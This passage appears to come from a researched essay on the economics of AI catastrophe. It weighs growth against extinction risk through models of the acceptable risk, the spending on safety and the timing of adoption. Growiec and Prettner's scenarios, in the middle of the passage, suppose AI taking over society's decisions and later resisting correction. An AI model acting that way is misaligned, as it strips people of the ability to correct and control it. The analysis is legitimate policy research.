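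This change makes security look much more valuable. With γ at 3 and cautious assumptions about the risk, society would give up about 10% of consumption to be free of major pandemics, and about 23% to be free of severe economic contractions. The two figures depend on each other. Roughly 40% of what people would pay to prevent pandemics comes from the danger that a contraction will also make them poorer. Preventing severe contractions would therefore reduce the amount worth spending on pandemic protection, even though the two risks are independent in the model.

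The simple algebra seemed to give the opposite result, because in it a better economy made security more valuable. The two cases differ in what people stand to lose. Extinction takes everything, so a society that is doing well loses more. The contractions and pandemics in this model cause losses in proportion to consumption, and when γ is above 1, such losses hurt less if people expect to be richer. In both cases, somebody has to forecast the economy before deciding how much security to buy.

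The convenient rule also no longer holds once deaths are included. A deadly catastrophe divides the population into survivors and victims, so the benefits of different policies can't just be added together, and the government has to work out the result of every combination of policies. This is easy with two dangers, which give four combinations, but seven dangers give 128.

The estimates depend heavily on the value of a statistical life, which is inferred from people's choices about very small risks. Applied to all Americans, it gives about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of 40 years of US output. Martin and Pindyck accept that this overstates what society would pay. Even when they cut the value of a life to two or three times lifetime consumption, preventing pandemics is worth 4 to 9% of consumption. The 2018 budget of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention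 was about $8 billion, well under 0.1% of consumption. When a measure costs so much less than it is worth, a government can go ahead without solving the whole problem.

### How economists set catastrophe aside

Amodei addresses security first, but economists who study transformative AI more often start with the economy and treat catastrophe separately.

Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, set out nine "Grand Challenges" for economists. Growth, innovation and the distribution of income come first, and safety risks come seventh. How they divide the questions is more informative than this order, which proves little, as with Amodei's essay. In a 2024 draft of the agenda, Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask under growth whether energy, computing power or raw materials will hold the economy back. They put the question of whether a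 catastrophe might end growth under safety, where they ask when it would be rational to slow AI down. They also describe the race between AI developers as a familiar economic problem, in which whoever moves fastest gains the benefit while everybody shares the danger.

*The Economics of Transformative AI*, a volume from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), has a similar layout. It grew out of a conference at Stanford in September 2025, where Brynjolfsson asked the speakers to "suspend disbelief", assume that something like Amodei's country of geniuses exists, and work out what follows for their own fields. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* describes sixteen studies in five parts, which run from the foundations of the subject through markets, labour and information to policy. The main treatment of existential risk is in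 the last study, in which Chad Jones estimates how much to spend on reducing it.

The speakers were asked to assume that powerful AI exists, not that it is safe. Several discuss serious dangers short of extinction. Joseph Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet, for instance, show how AI could make producing original information unprofitable, until reliable knowledge becomes scarce. Still, most of the studies examine an economy in which powerful AI works and no catastrophe has happened.

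Assuming that security is solved matters more for some studies than for others. Manning and Aguirre estimate that 7.2 million American workers, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are highly exposed to AI and would find it hard to adapt. A government could use that figure to decide where to offer help without changing *p* very much. Korinek and Lockwood propose that governments move from taxing wages to taxing consumption, and later tax autonomous AI systems directly. Taxing AI systems might slow AI development. The best tax rate is higher than it would be on public finance grounds alone if slower development is safer, but lower if it gives the lead to a more reckless country.

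The public statement *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and far faster. It names "large-scale job displacement" as a risk and "major gains in living standards" as an opportunity, but does not mention catastrophe, whether from misuse, war or loss of control. Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Tom Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, organised the statement, and the lab announced it on 13 July with more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates.

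The omission doesn't show that the signatories think these dangers are unimportant. The statement is only a few sentences long, and the word "including" before job displacement leaves room for other risks. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) counted nearly 2,000 signatories two days later and attributed the broad agreement to the organisers' decision to keep the text short and vague. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the statement as a request for better ways of seeing what is happening, not a programme of policies.

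The argument that followed was also about the economy. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and said that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who signed, replied that AI needs steering because companies are now trying to build systems that displace people from meaningful work. Neither mentioned catastrophe in the remarks Axios quotes, but Cochrane's nuclear example shows why it matters. Rules meant to prevent accidents made reactors more expensive, and judging whether regulators were right means considering the risk of accidents as well as the lost electricity.

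### The case for dividing the work

The best defence of the economists is that working out *G* is already hard enough. Researchers can't yet agree on which jobs AI threatens. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment company Apollo, compared five ways to measure a job's exposure to AI. The measures disagree most about the jobs that people worry about most, such as telemarketing, tax preparation and writing. A labour market expert who switched to studying the chance of an engineered epidemic would probably add little to what biologists already know.

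Leaving out catastrophe also keeps the models simple enough to understand. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue for theoretical models because there is little historical evidence about anything like transformative AI. A model of wages depends on a few assumptions, and a reader can change one and see what happens. If the model also contained a guess about how wages affect the risk of catastrophe, it would be harder to tell whether a result came from the economics or from the guess. For policies that don't affect *p*, the extra work would not change the results.

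A less respectable reason is that papers about catastrophe may be hard to publish, as *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, an online guide for researchers, suggests. The guide points out that economists like to study trade-offs, in which people give up a little of one thing for a little of another, and extinction is too extreme to fit this style well. It suggests that the subject may be neglected as a result. If so, the small number of papers on catastrophe doesn't show that economists have considered it and found it unimportant.

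Economists sometimes rule out catastrophe with an assumption inside a proof, where it is easy to miss. In 2015 Carroll studied how an employer should pay a worker whose actions she can't fully observe. He proved that if she doesn't know everything the worker might do, the best contract pays a fixed share of what the worker produces. The proof assumes that nothing the worker does can harm her severely. This is reasonable for a salesman, but according to the guide it fails for AI agents. Anyone who used Carroll's result to design incentives for such agents would be assuming that security is solved, perhaps without knowing it.

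Dividing the work also requires somebody to combine the results. In one chain of effects that the guide sketches, growth changes inequality, inequality changes how people vote, and votes change the regulation of AI companies, which affects how recklessly those companies race. A specialist could do excellent work on one of these links without ever seeing the whole chain. The NBER volume doesn't combine its results into advice, because the NBER doesn't allow its publications to recommend policies.

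Economists could make that job easier without estimating *p* themselves. If a policy raises *G* by a fraction *g*, it remains worthwhile as long as *p* rises by less than (1 − *p*)*g*/(1 + *g*). With *p* at 5%, a policy that adds 0.1% to *G* stops being worthwhile once it raises *p* by about a tenth of a percentage point. If economists published this limit with their forecasts, security specialists could judge whether the policy would raise *p* by more than the limit, which is much easier than estimating how likely catastrophe is overall.

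The formula gives implausible results for gains as large as some people expect from transformative AI. If AI doubled *G*, the formula would allow *p* to rise from 5% to 52.5%, but hardly anybody would accept a worse than even chance of extinction in return for twice the income. The formula wrongly treats twice the income as twice the value. People who already live comfortably gain much less from extra money than they would lose by dying.

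## How do economists weigh growth against the risk of catastrophe?

To weigh a higher income against a higher chance of dying, economists have to measure both in the same unit. Governments already do this when they decide whether a safer road is worth its cost, valuing a statistical life at about $10 million. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has applied the method to human extinction in two papers. In one, he asks how long people should use a dangerous AI, and in the other, how much they should spend on making it safer.

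### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) begins with the value of a year of life. A 40-year-old American may live another 40 years, so valuing those years at $10 million makes each one worth $250,000. That is about six times average annual consumption of about $40,000. People would therefore give up roughly 6% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1% chance of losing that year.

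He then imagines an AI that raises consumption at a rate *g* and brings a chance δ of extinction for every year of use. Society decides in advance to use it for *T* years and then switches it off for good. To keep the algebra short, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. If consumption today is 1, the survivors consume *c* = e^(*gT*) every year from then on, and the chance of surviving is e^(−δ*T*). Society chooses *T* to maximise

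e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*)

Here *u*(*c*) is the utility of living for a year with consumption *c*, and being dead has a utility of zero.

One more year of use brings a chance δ of losing everything, which costs δ*u*(*c*). It also raises consumption by *gc*, which is worth *gcu*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the utility of one extra unit. Society should carry on while the gain is larger than the loss, and stop when

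*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*cu*′(*c*)) = *g*/δ

The left side, *v*(*c*), is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. It is 6 today and rises as people grow richer, because they enjoy each year more and gain less from extra money. Population size and the discount rate drop out because they change the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

Suppose growth with AI, *g*, is 10% a year and the risk of extinction, δ, is 1% a year, so that *g*/δ is 10. Society should then use the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six today. How long that takes depends on risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic and the value of a year of life is *v*(*c*) = 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 when consumption is about 55 times today's. At 10% growth a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction in that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If γ is 2, *v*(*c*)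 = 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today's.

| γ | Final consumption (today = 1) | Years of use | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

If δ is 2%, *g*/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should not use the AI at all, for any of these values of γ. With logarithmic utility, raising the annual risk from 1% to 2% therefore cuts the period of use from 40 years to zero. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up" and offers the model as a way to see which assumptions matter, not as advice on whether to stop AI.

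The model also overstates the benefit of AI, because it assumes that consumption never grows without it. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (2024) adds ordinary growth of 2% a year while the AI is switched off. This cuts the optimal period of use from 37 years to 15 in one case and to zero in another. The effect is smaller when AI makes the economy grow very fast, because people who are already much richer gain less from a further 2% a year.

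### Why infinite wealth changes so little

The results for γ of 1 and 2 are so far apart because utility has an upper limit only when γ is 2. In that case, a year's utility in Jones's model is 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6 at today's consumption and can never exceed 7 however rich people become. Growth can therefore add at most a sixth to the value of being alive. When γ is 1, utility is 6 + ln *c*, which rises without limit as consumption grows.

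Jones tests this with a second model, in which society either adopts AI permanently or never does. If it adopts AI, it faces the whole risk of extinction at that moment. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The table shows the largest risk worth accepting for four kinds of benefit, including a "singularity" that immediately makes consumption infinite.

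| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption, half the death rate | 95% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

If people would otherwise stay as rich as they are now, a rise in utility from 6 to 7 would justify a one-in-seven (about 14%) risk of losing everything. But after Jones discounts the future, ordinary growth would bring half of that gain anyway, so people should accept only half the risk, which gives the 7.1%.

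If γ is 1 or lower, infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain death. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a higher γ. That is reasonable, but the model's caution then partly reflects a judgement about which answers are acceptable. Most estimates of γ from people's behaviour are also above 1, but they come from choices about ordinary changes in income. Nobody has observed how people value an income 55 times as large.

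### Why longer lives reverse the caution

The last two rows of the table show a much greater tolerance for risk. The ceiling on utility limits the value of extra consumption but not of extra years of life. An AI that could cure cancer or slow ageing would therefore put years of life at risk but also offer more of them.

In the second model, discounting and deaths together reduce the weight on future years by 2% a year without AI, and by 1.5% a year if AI halves the death rate. The weights add up to 50 weighted years of life without AI and 67 with it. Society could therefore accept a one-in-four chance of losing all 67 and still break even, before counting any gain in consumption. This is why the figures for γ of 2 and 3 are all a little above 25%.

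Caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI leaves death rates unchanged, but raises it if AI lengthens lives. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, because extinction would destroy a future that is valued more. If AI halves the death rate, the same change in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The 91% figure depends on the birth rate never falling, so that longer lives make the population grow faster forever. With a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling the length of life would justify a risk of up to 50%.

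Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this argument furthest. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom's older maxipok rule led to extreme caution because it counts everyone who might ever live, while this calculation counts only people who already exist and will die soon without help.

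All these results attribute the whole improvement in medicine to the risky AI. If a safer, more specialised system could deliver half of it, only the other half would count in favour of taking the risk. If people could have the same treatments a few years later with less danger, the choice would be about timing, which is the subject of the next section.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

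In *The A.I. Dilemma*, society can only accept the danger or refuse it. Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI whatever happens, and asks what share of GDP should go on making it safer. If that share is *s*, the best choice satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests it is at least 0.01, which is very low. He assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next two decades. He divides a $10 million value of life by annual consumption, which he now puts at $56,000 a person, to get about 180. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

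A 1% risk to a life worth $10 million is an expected loss of $100,000. One hundredth of that is $1,000, or 1.8% of a year's consumption.

Jones then builds a fuller model, because safety spending should become less effective as the best projects run out. In his main case, the danger comes after ten years and spending can remove at most half of the risk. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of this avoidable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level of spending falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is half as large, and rises to 23.2% if it is twice as large.

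Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also tried ten million combinations, with risks from zero to 2% and a value of life between $5 million and $15 million. On average, the best share of GDP to spend on safety was 8.1%. In about a third of the combinations, the best policy was to spend nothing, because the danger was small or safety work achieved little. In the main case, the best spending falls to zero if the assumed risk is lowered to 0.1% or if the spending is made five times less effective.

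The 15.8% figure, from the March 2025 draft, is hard to reconcile with the value of life used to calculate it. Spending that share every year would cost someone who consumes $56,000 a year about $88,000 over the decade. It would lower the risk of extinction by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to include the benefits of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If it included all ten years of costs, the main case would justify no spending, and 15.8% would be the right answer for a risk of 10%. The 1.8% figure would become 0.18% a year if the spending had to last a decade, and the simulated average is presumably too high for the same reason.

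A 10% risk is in line with estimates from the field. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. His broader argument also holds at a risk of 1%. Spending 1% of US GDP for ten years would cost about $8,500 a person, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by 0.085 percentage points, about a twelfth of the total. Engineers would have to judge whether safety research can achieve that reduction, because changing the assumed value of life doesn't answer the question.

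### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones uses the Covid-19 pandemic to argue that spending large sums to reduce the risk from AI is realistic. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people limited their economic activity in response to a disease that killed around 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

This shows that a rich country can give up a lot of income in an emergency, but it offers little evidence about how much it should give up. Jones accepts that few people think 4% was the right amount. In a report on his work by Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), he concluded only that large spending is easy to justify when it prevents deaths. The 0.3% is also the wrong number for judging value for money, because it counts the people who died despite the precautions rather than the deaths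 the precautions prevented.

The two cases also differ in who benefits from a sacrifice. People who stayed at home in 2020 immediately lowered their own chance of infection, whereas someone who pays for AI safety research lowers everyone's risk by the same minute amount, and so has a reason to let others pay. Covid-19 is therefore weaker evidence of how much people would contribute voluntarily than of how much tax a government might persuade them to accept.

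### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Jones treats the danger as a single event. Jakub Growiec of the Warsaw School of Economics and Klaus Prettner of the Vienna University of Economics and Business think that it could also come long after AI has taken charge. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a revised version of a 2025 paper, break the risk into four steps. Transformative AI arrives with probability *p*₁ and takes over the main decisions in society with probability *p*₂. Its goals conflict with human welfare from the start with probability *p*₃. If they don't, there is still a probability *p*₄ that the AI goes wrong later and resists correction. The chance of extinction or permanent loss of human control is then

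*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If each of the four steps has a probability of 50%, the total probability of catastrophe is 19%. Growiec and Prettner show that different views of the steps can lead to the same total. Someone who thinks that AI will certainly arrive but will probably stay under control may also end up near 20%, although the two views imply very different chances of prosperity.

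They then ask what risk a planner acting for humanity would accept in return for growth of 30% a year instead of 1.75%. With γ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would accept at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would want at least 196 years first. If the danger kept rising as people consumed more, the planner would never accept the trade. With γ at 1, the planner would accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction, or certain extinction after 42 years. The 42-year result depends heavily on discounting, because at 3% a year people born a century from now count for so little that two generations of very fast growth can outweigh all of them.

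The 0.28% figure depends on an implausibly high value of life, so it supports putting security first less strongly than it appears to. Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero when consumption is at the minimum a person needs to survive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would put the minimum at roughly a dollar a year. With γ at 1.5, this makes one year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses six. Using six in their calculation, with everything else unchanged, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

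The problem is much smaller when γ is 1, because a year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner use this case to estimate how much the planner would pay for safety. To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever. This is less extreme than it sounds, because the payments begin only when AI has taken over and consumption is growing by 30% a year. Even after paying, people would be as rich as they are today within about seven years. Most of the money would come from wealth that doesn't exist yet, so the figure is a poor guide to what a government should spend now.

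These models imply that the world spends far too little on AI safety, with one estimate putting the total at about $50 million for 2020. That conclusion is much more reliable than the models' exact percentages. Spending has grown since then, but the 2020 figure was so small that almost any of the models would have supported a higher one.

Their calculation of the acceptable risk also leaves out a future they describe, in which people keep control of powerful AI and the economy grows somewhat faster than today. In their account, growth of 30% requires AI to take over decisions, because slow human managers would otherwise hold the economy back. If the future with human control is possible, the gain from handing over control is smaller than they assume, and so is the risk worth taking for it.

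### Invented risks

Models of this kind can't establish how dangerous AI is. Jones chose 1% and 2% because they illustrate his point. Growiec and Prettner made up their four probabilities to match the published guesses of well-known people, which range from below 0.01% to above 95%. The models are mainly useful for finding the highest acceptable risk, which a reader can then compare with evidence about the real risk. With γ at 2 and no medical benefits, someone who puts the risk at 10% and someone who puts it at 20% should both reject AI even if it would bring infinite wealth, so they don't need to agree on the risk to reach the same decision.

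*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a more recent paper, models an AI laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, better models and safety research. At full speed, the chance of people losing control of AI is 75%, a figure Gan takes from the forecasters of the AI Futures Project. Under one plan for slower development, the risk falls to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Gan reports the two numbers separately instead of converting them into a single total, which is more transparent but leaves others to make the trade-off. By Jones's standards, the plan is a great improvement, but the remaining 8% is more than he would accept for fast growth if γ were 2.

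### One person standing for everybody

Both of Jones's models describe a society of identical people who share equally in the growth. Real people consume different amounts, so they would disagree about the risk even if they all had the same γ. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at 2.5 years of her own consumption, and someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13. If AI brings 10% growth and a 2% annual risk, the poorer person should want to use it, while the richer one should refuse even if the risk were 1%. Using an average person hides this disagreement. The people who decide how fast to build AI are mostly very rich, so if the model described them well, they would be the most cautious people in the world. Growiec and Prettner suspect that they are less cautious than most people, and that competition makes them even less so.

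The people who bear the risk may also not share in the growth. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) adds Jones's extinction risk to a model in which a typical household's share of consumption falls while that of AI companies' owners rises. In its main example, AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. That household has no reason to accept any risk of extinction, because it would be worse off even if AI caused no catastrophe. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote the specification and had AI agents produce most of the paper.

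The paper also argues that households may sensibly oppose AI that would benefit society as a whole, because they can't buy shares in the private companies that stand to gain. Chen notes in a preface that the formal proof holds only if there is no risk of extinction. Even without the proof, a government that shared the gains more widely would make ordinary people willing to accept more risk, so decisions about AI safety depend partly on how wealth is distributed.

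No single planner decides whether to build AI, so *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing firms instead. When the market is large enough, the firms race to build human-level AI even though reaching it has a negative expected value. A calculation like Jones's can show that society should stop, but it doesn't give any individual firm a reason to stop.

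### Future generations

Jones deliberately counts only people alive now in his spending estimates, to show that a case for safety doesn't depend on controversial views about the value of future people. Adding one future generation of equal size raises his main estimate from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. The higher estimate has the same problem with counting costs, but the direction of the change is clear, and most people care at least somewhat about their grandchildren.

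The weight given to future people depends on the discount rate, which the risk of extinction may change. Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Paradox of Doom* that parents can partly make up for their own mortality by having children who will outlive them, but nobody can make up for extinction this way. A higher risk of extinction therefore makes people more impatient and gives them less reason to invest in the future, including in measures to reduce that risk. If this is right, discount rates taken from people's behaviour will be too high when long-term safety matters most, so a planner would have to choose the rate on ethical grounds.

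### Harms that the scale does not record

The models cover only one security risk, human extinction. Growiec and Prettner say that they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, which they think suggests the total danger is greater. But adding those harms would not always strengthen the case for caution, because most of them kill few people or none.

Jones's method can handle catastrophes that kill only part of the population, like the pandemics Martin and Pindyck analyzed. It treats the death of 10% of the population as equal to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person faces the same risk of dying either way. Jones accepts that many people see a great difference between the two, because survivors of an epidemic can rebuild. Someone who shares that view should accept less risk of extinction than his tables allow.

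Crimes that cost only money would lower *g*. If hackers destroyed 1% of output a year, this would have the same effect in the model as a 1% loss from bad weather. The surveillance platform in Mali would have no weight, because it killed nobody and had no obvious effect on consumption. A government that used AI to make its citizens rich and healthy would count as a complete success, even if it also left them unable to object.

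Economists can compare growth with the risk of catastrophe by putting both on a single scale, but that scale leaves out what it can't measure, including political freedom and meaningful work, which are among the things people most fear losing. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects that consumption, total utility and survival omit much of what would make life good after AI has taken over most work. In Jones's model, for example, people who lose their jobs but receive a generous income suffer no loss, although many of them would miss their work.

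### What this means for lexical priority

None of these models gives security lexical priority under ordinary assumptions. Even with γ at 3, Jones's planner accepts a 2.6% chance of extinction in return for infinite consumption. Under lexical priority, the planner would refuse even a one-in-a-billion chance. The advice not to use AI at all when the annual risk is 2% also depends on how much AI raises consumption. If the increase were more than 12% a year instead of 10%, using AI for a while would be worthwhile.

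Jones's model gives lexical priority to safety in one extreme case and to the economy in another. If society doesn't discount the future and AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls to zero. If γ is 1 or less and AI brings infinite consumption, society should accept any risk short of certainty. Both results depend on treating something as infinite, the future in the first case and consumption in the second, so anyone who doubts those assumptions has no reason to accept either ranking.

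The models don't refute lexical priority as a moral principle, because they assume from the start that people may trade lives for money. The $10 million figure comes largely from the extra pay that workers accept for slightly more dangerous jobs. Those workers choose the risk and are paid for it, whereas a company that builds dangerous AI imposes the risk on people who haven't agreed to it and may not share in the profits. A person can therefore consistently believe that a miner may accept a little more danger for higher pay, but that nobody may endanger everyone else for money. But a government that applied this principle to every risk, however small, could not permit road traffic or air travel.

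Policymakers can still favor security in most cases without giving it lexical priority. If γ is 2 and AI does not lengthen lives, a risk of extinction above about 7% outweighs any economic gain. Below that level, the choice depends on how much each measure achieves. The official with $1 billion for biosecurity and retraining could use the value of life to judge her adviser's proposal to move another $50 million from retraining to biosecurity. If the retraining is worth what it costs, the move makes sense when it would prevent at least five expected deaths. For an epidemic that would kill ten million Americans, that means lowering its probability by at least one in two million.

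## Should the economic gains wait until the risks are better understood?

Jones's planner can only accept the danger of AI or limit how long people are exposed to it. A government can also postpone the decision until it knows more, which is what "security first" means as a claim about timing. Amodei's call in September 2026 for companies to improve their models more slowly is an example. Waiting makes sense if the extra time reduces the danger or teaches people something about it, and if a mistaken decision to go ahead would be hard to correct later.

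Suppose a bank could save $10 million a year for ten years by letting AI run its payments, but there is a 20% chance of a flaw that would cost it $200 million. If the bank adopts the system now and can't switch back, it can expect to gain $60 million, which is $100 million in savings minus 20% of $200 million. If a year of testing would show whether the flaw exists, the bank should wait, because an 80% chance of nine years' savings is worth $72 million.

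Either of two changes would reverse this advice. If the bank could switch the system off when the flaw appeared after a year, and lose only $20 million, adopting now would be worth $78 million. If testing couldn't reveal the flaw, waiting a year would only cut the expected gain from $60 million to $50 million. Much of the disagreement among economists is about which of these cases AI resembles.

### Why slow adoption can be best

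In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy in which every sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Their examples include cyberattacks, disinformation and mass unemployment, so a disaster can be a security failure or an economic one. If a disaster happens, some sectors can't switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that students were learning less.

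Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster will happen, but people grow more optimistic with each year that passes without one. In the main numerical example, the probability that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%, and a disaster that does happen takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, the probability has fallen to about 8%.

A sector should switch once

extra output this year > *μλη* × the loss from being unable to switch back

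Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, *λ* is the chance that it happens this year if it is ever going to, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. At the start these are 20%, 5% and 50%, and their product is 0.5%. A possible loss of $100 billion therefore justifies giving up as much as $500 million of extra output a year.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the sectors that could do least harm should switch to the new technology first. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, every sector should have switched after about 40 years. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, that takes almost 60 years. This is because the model assumes that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster improvement then makes permanent damage much worse, while delaying adoption by a few years loses little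 compared with the value of the future. The result holds only if a disaster would do more damage than the technology is worth. If the damage would be smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

These figures are a poor guide to how long to wait before adopting AI. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting forgoes no gains at first, and with the slower rate of improvement it is only 27% better after 40 years. The model also doesn't work for the growth of 10 to 20% a year that Amodei thinks possible, because growth has to stay below the discount rate, which is 4% in the example, or the value of the future becomes infinite.

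The argument about companies doesn't depend on these numbers. A company considers only the damage it would suffer itself, so it adopts the technology too early. High-risk sectors may also adopt it before safer ones. A social media platform, for example, can profit from disinformation that harms democracy. The same tax on every sector would delay them all without changing the order. A separate tax for each sector would work better, but regulators would need to know a lot about possible damages. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a simpler rule, under which low-risk sectors could use the technology freely and high-risk sectors would have to wait until a set date. Under this rule, most of the economic gains would not have to be delayed for security reasons.

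### Harms that appear only in use

In this model, people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, examines the case where regulators learn from real-world use. Faster adoption is then generally better because it reveals harms sooner, and the argument for it is stronger if people can reverse the decision to adopt. If all learning came from use, the probability of disaster in the earlier example would stay at 20% for as long as society waited.

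Economic Policy's *AI harms and adoption*, a summary of Gans's study, cites the replacement of workers as a harm that is hard to assess without real deployment. A laboratory can measure whether an AI system drafts a good contract, but not whether law firms would respond by dismissing junior lawyers or by taking on more clients.

Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might teach people about the dangers, and they leave the question to future research. The disagreement is mainly about where information comes from, and the answer probably differs between harms. The British hacking exercise exposed dangerous behaviour in a test, though the test also affected outsiders. For the most severe risks, early use could reveal the danger only by causing the catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner argue that trial and error won't work once AI has taken over society's main decisions, because people could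 no longer correct it.

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans proposed small-scale experiments as an alternative to a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit them. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, work out a similar policy in two stages. The regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial, and then uses the results of any trial to approve or withdraw it. A tax on expected harm would not do as well, because developers and regulators disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what a developer expects.

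Limited trials can detect harms that appear quickly and on a small scale, such as bad medical advice. A trial with a few thousand users would provide little evidence about mass unemployment, or about a danger that emerges only when millions of copies of a system work together.

### Faster growth as a route to safety

Existing technology is already dangerous, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth*, but the case for waiting usually assumes that the world is safe in the meantime. If nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and other inventions carried a constant 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe each year, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and almost no chance of surviving 10,000. Survival in the very long run therefore requires the annual risk to fall towards zero, which stopping all technological progress would prevent.

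Let *A* be the level of technology, δ(*A*) the annual risk at that level, and *Ȧ* the speed at which technology advances. Crossing a small stretch d*A* takes d*A*/*Ȧ* years, so the total risk over time is

∫ (δ(*A*)/*Ȧ*) d*A*

and the chance of survival is *e* raised to minus this total. A higher speed lowers the total, because people spend less time at each dangerous level. If a dangerous stage has an annual risk of 0.1% and lasts 50 years, it adds 5% to the total, but crossing it in 25 years adds only 2.5%. This can be true even if acceleration raises the annual risk for a while by bringing dangerous inventions forward.

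The formula gives no reason to expect advanced technology to become safer, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that rising wealth does. In their model, as in Jones's, people value safety more as they grow richer, so a society that accepts dangerous technology for the sake of income when it is poor will give up income for safety once it is rich. The annual risk can therefore rise and then fall, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops.

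In their illustration, the annual risk is 0.1% today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has roughly a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe for good. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, but a one-off risk of just over 1% from the leap would cancel the gain. AI researchers in the survey Jones cites gave median estimates of 5 or 10%, well above that threshold.

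Some evidence suggests that richer societies care more about safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) interprets the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy as a shift toward safety. But people can see the climate changing and respond gradually, whereas a one-time catastrophe gives no such warning.

### What would overturn this result

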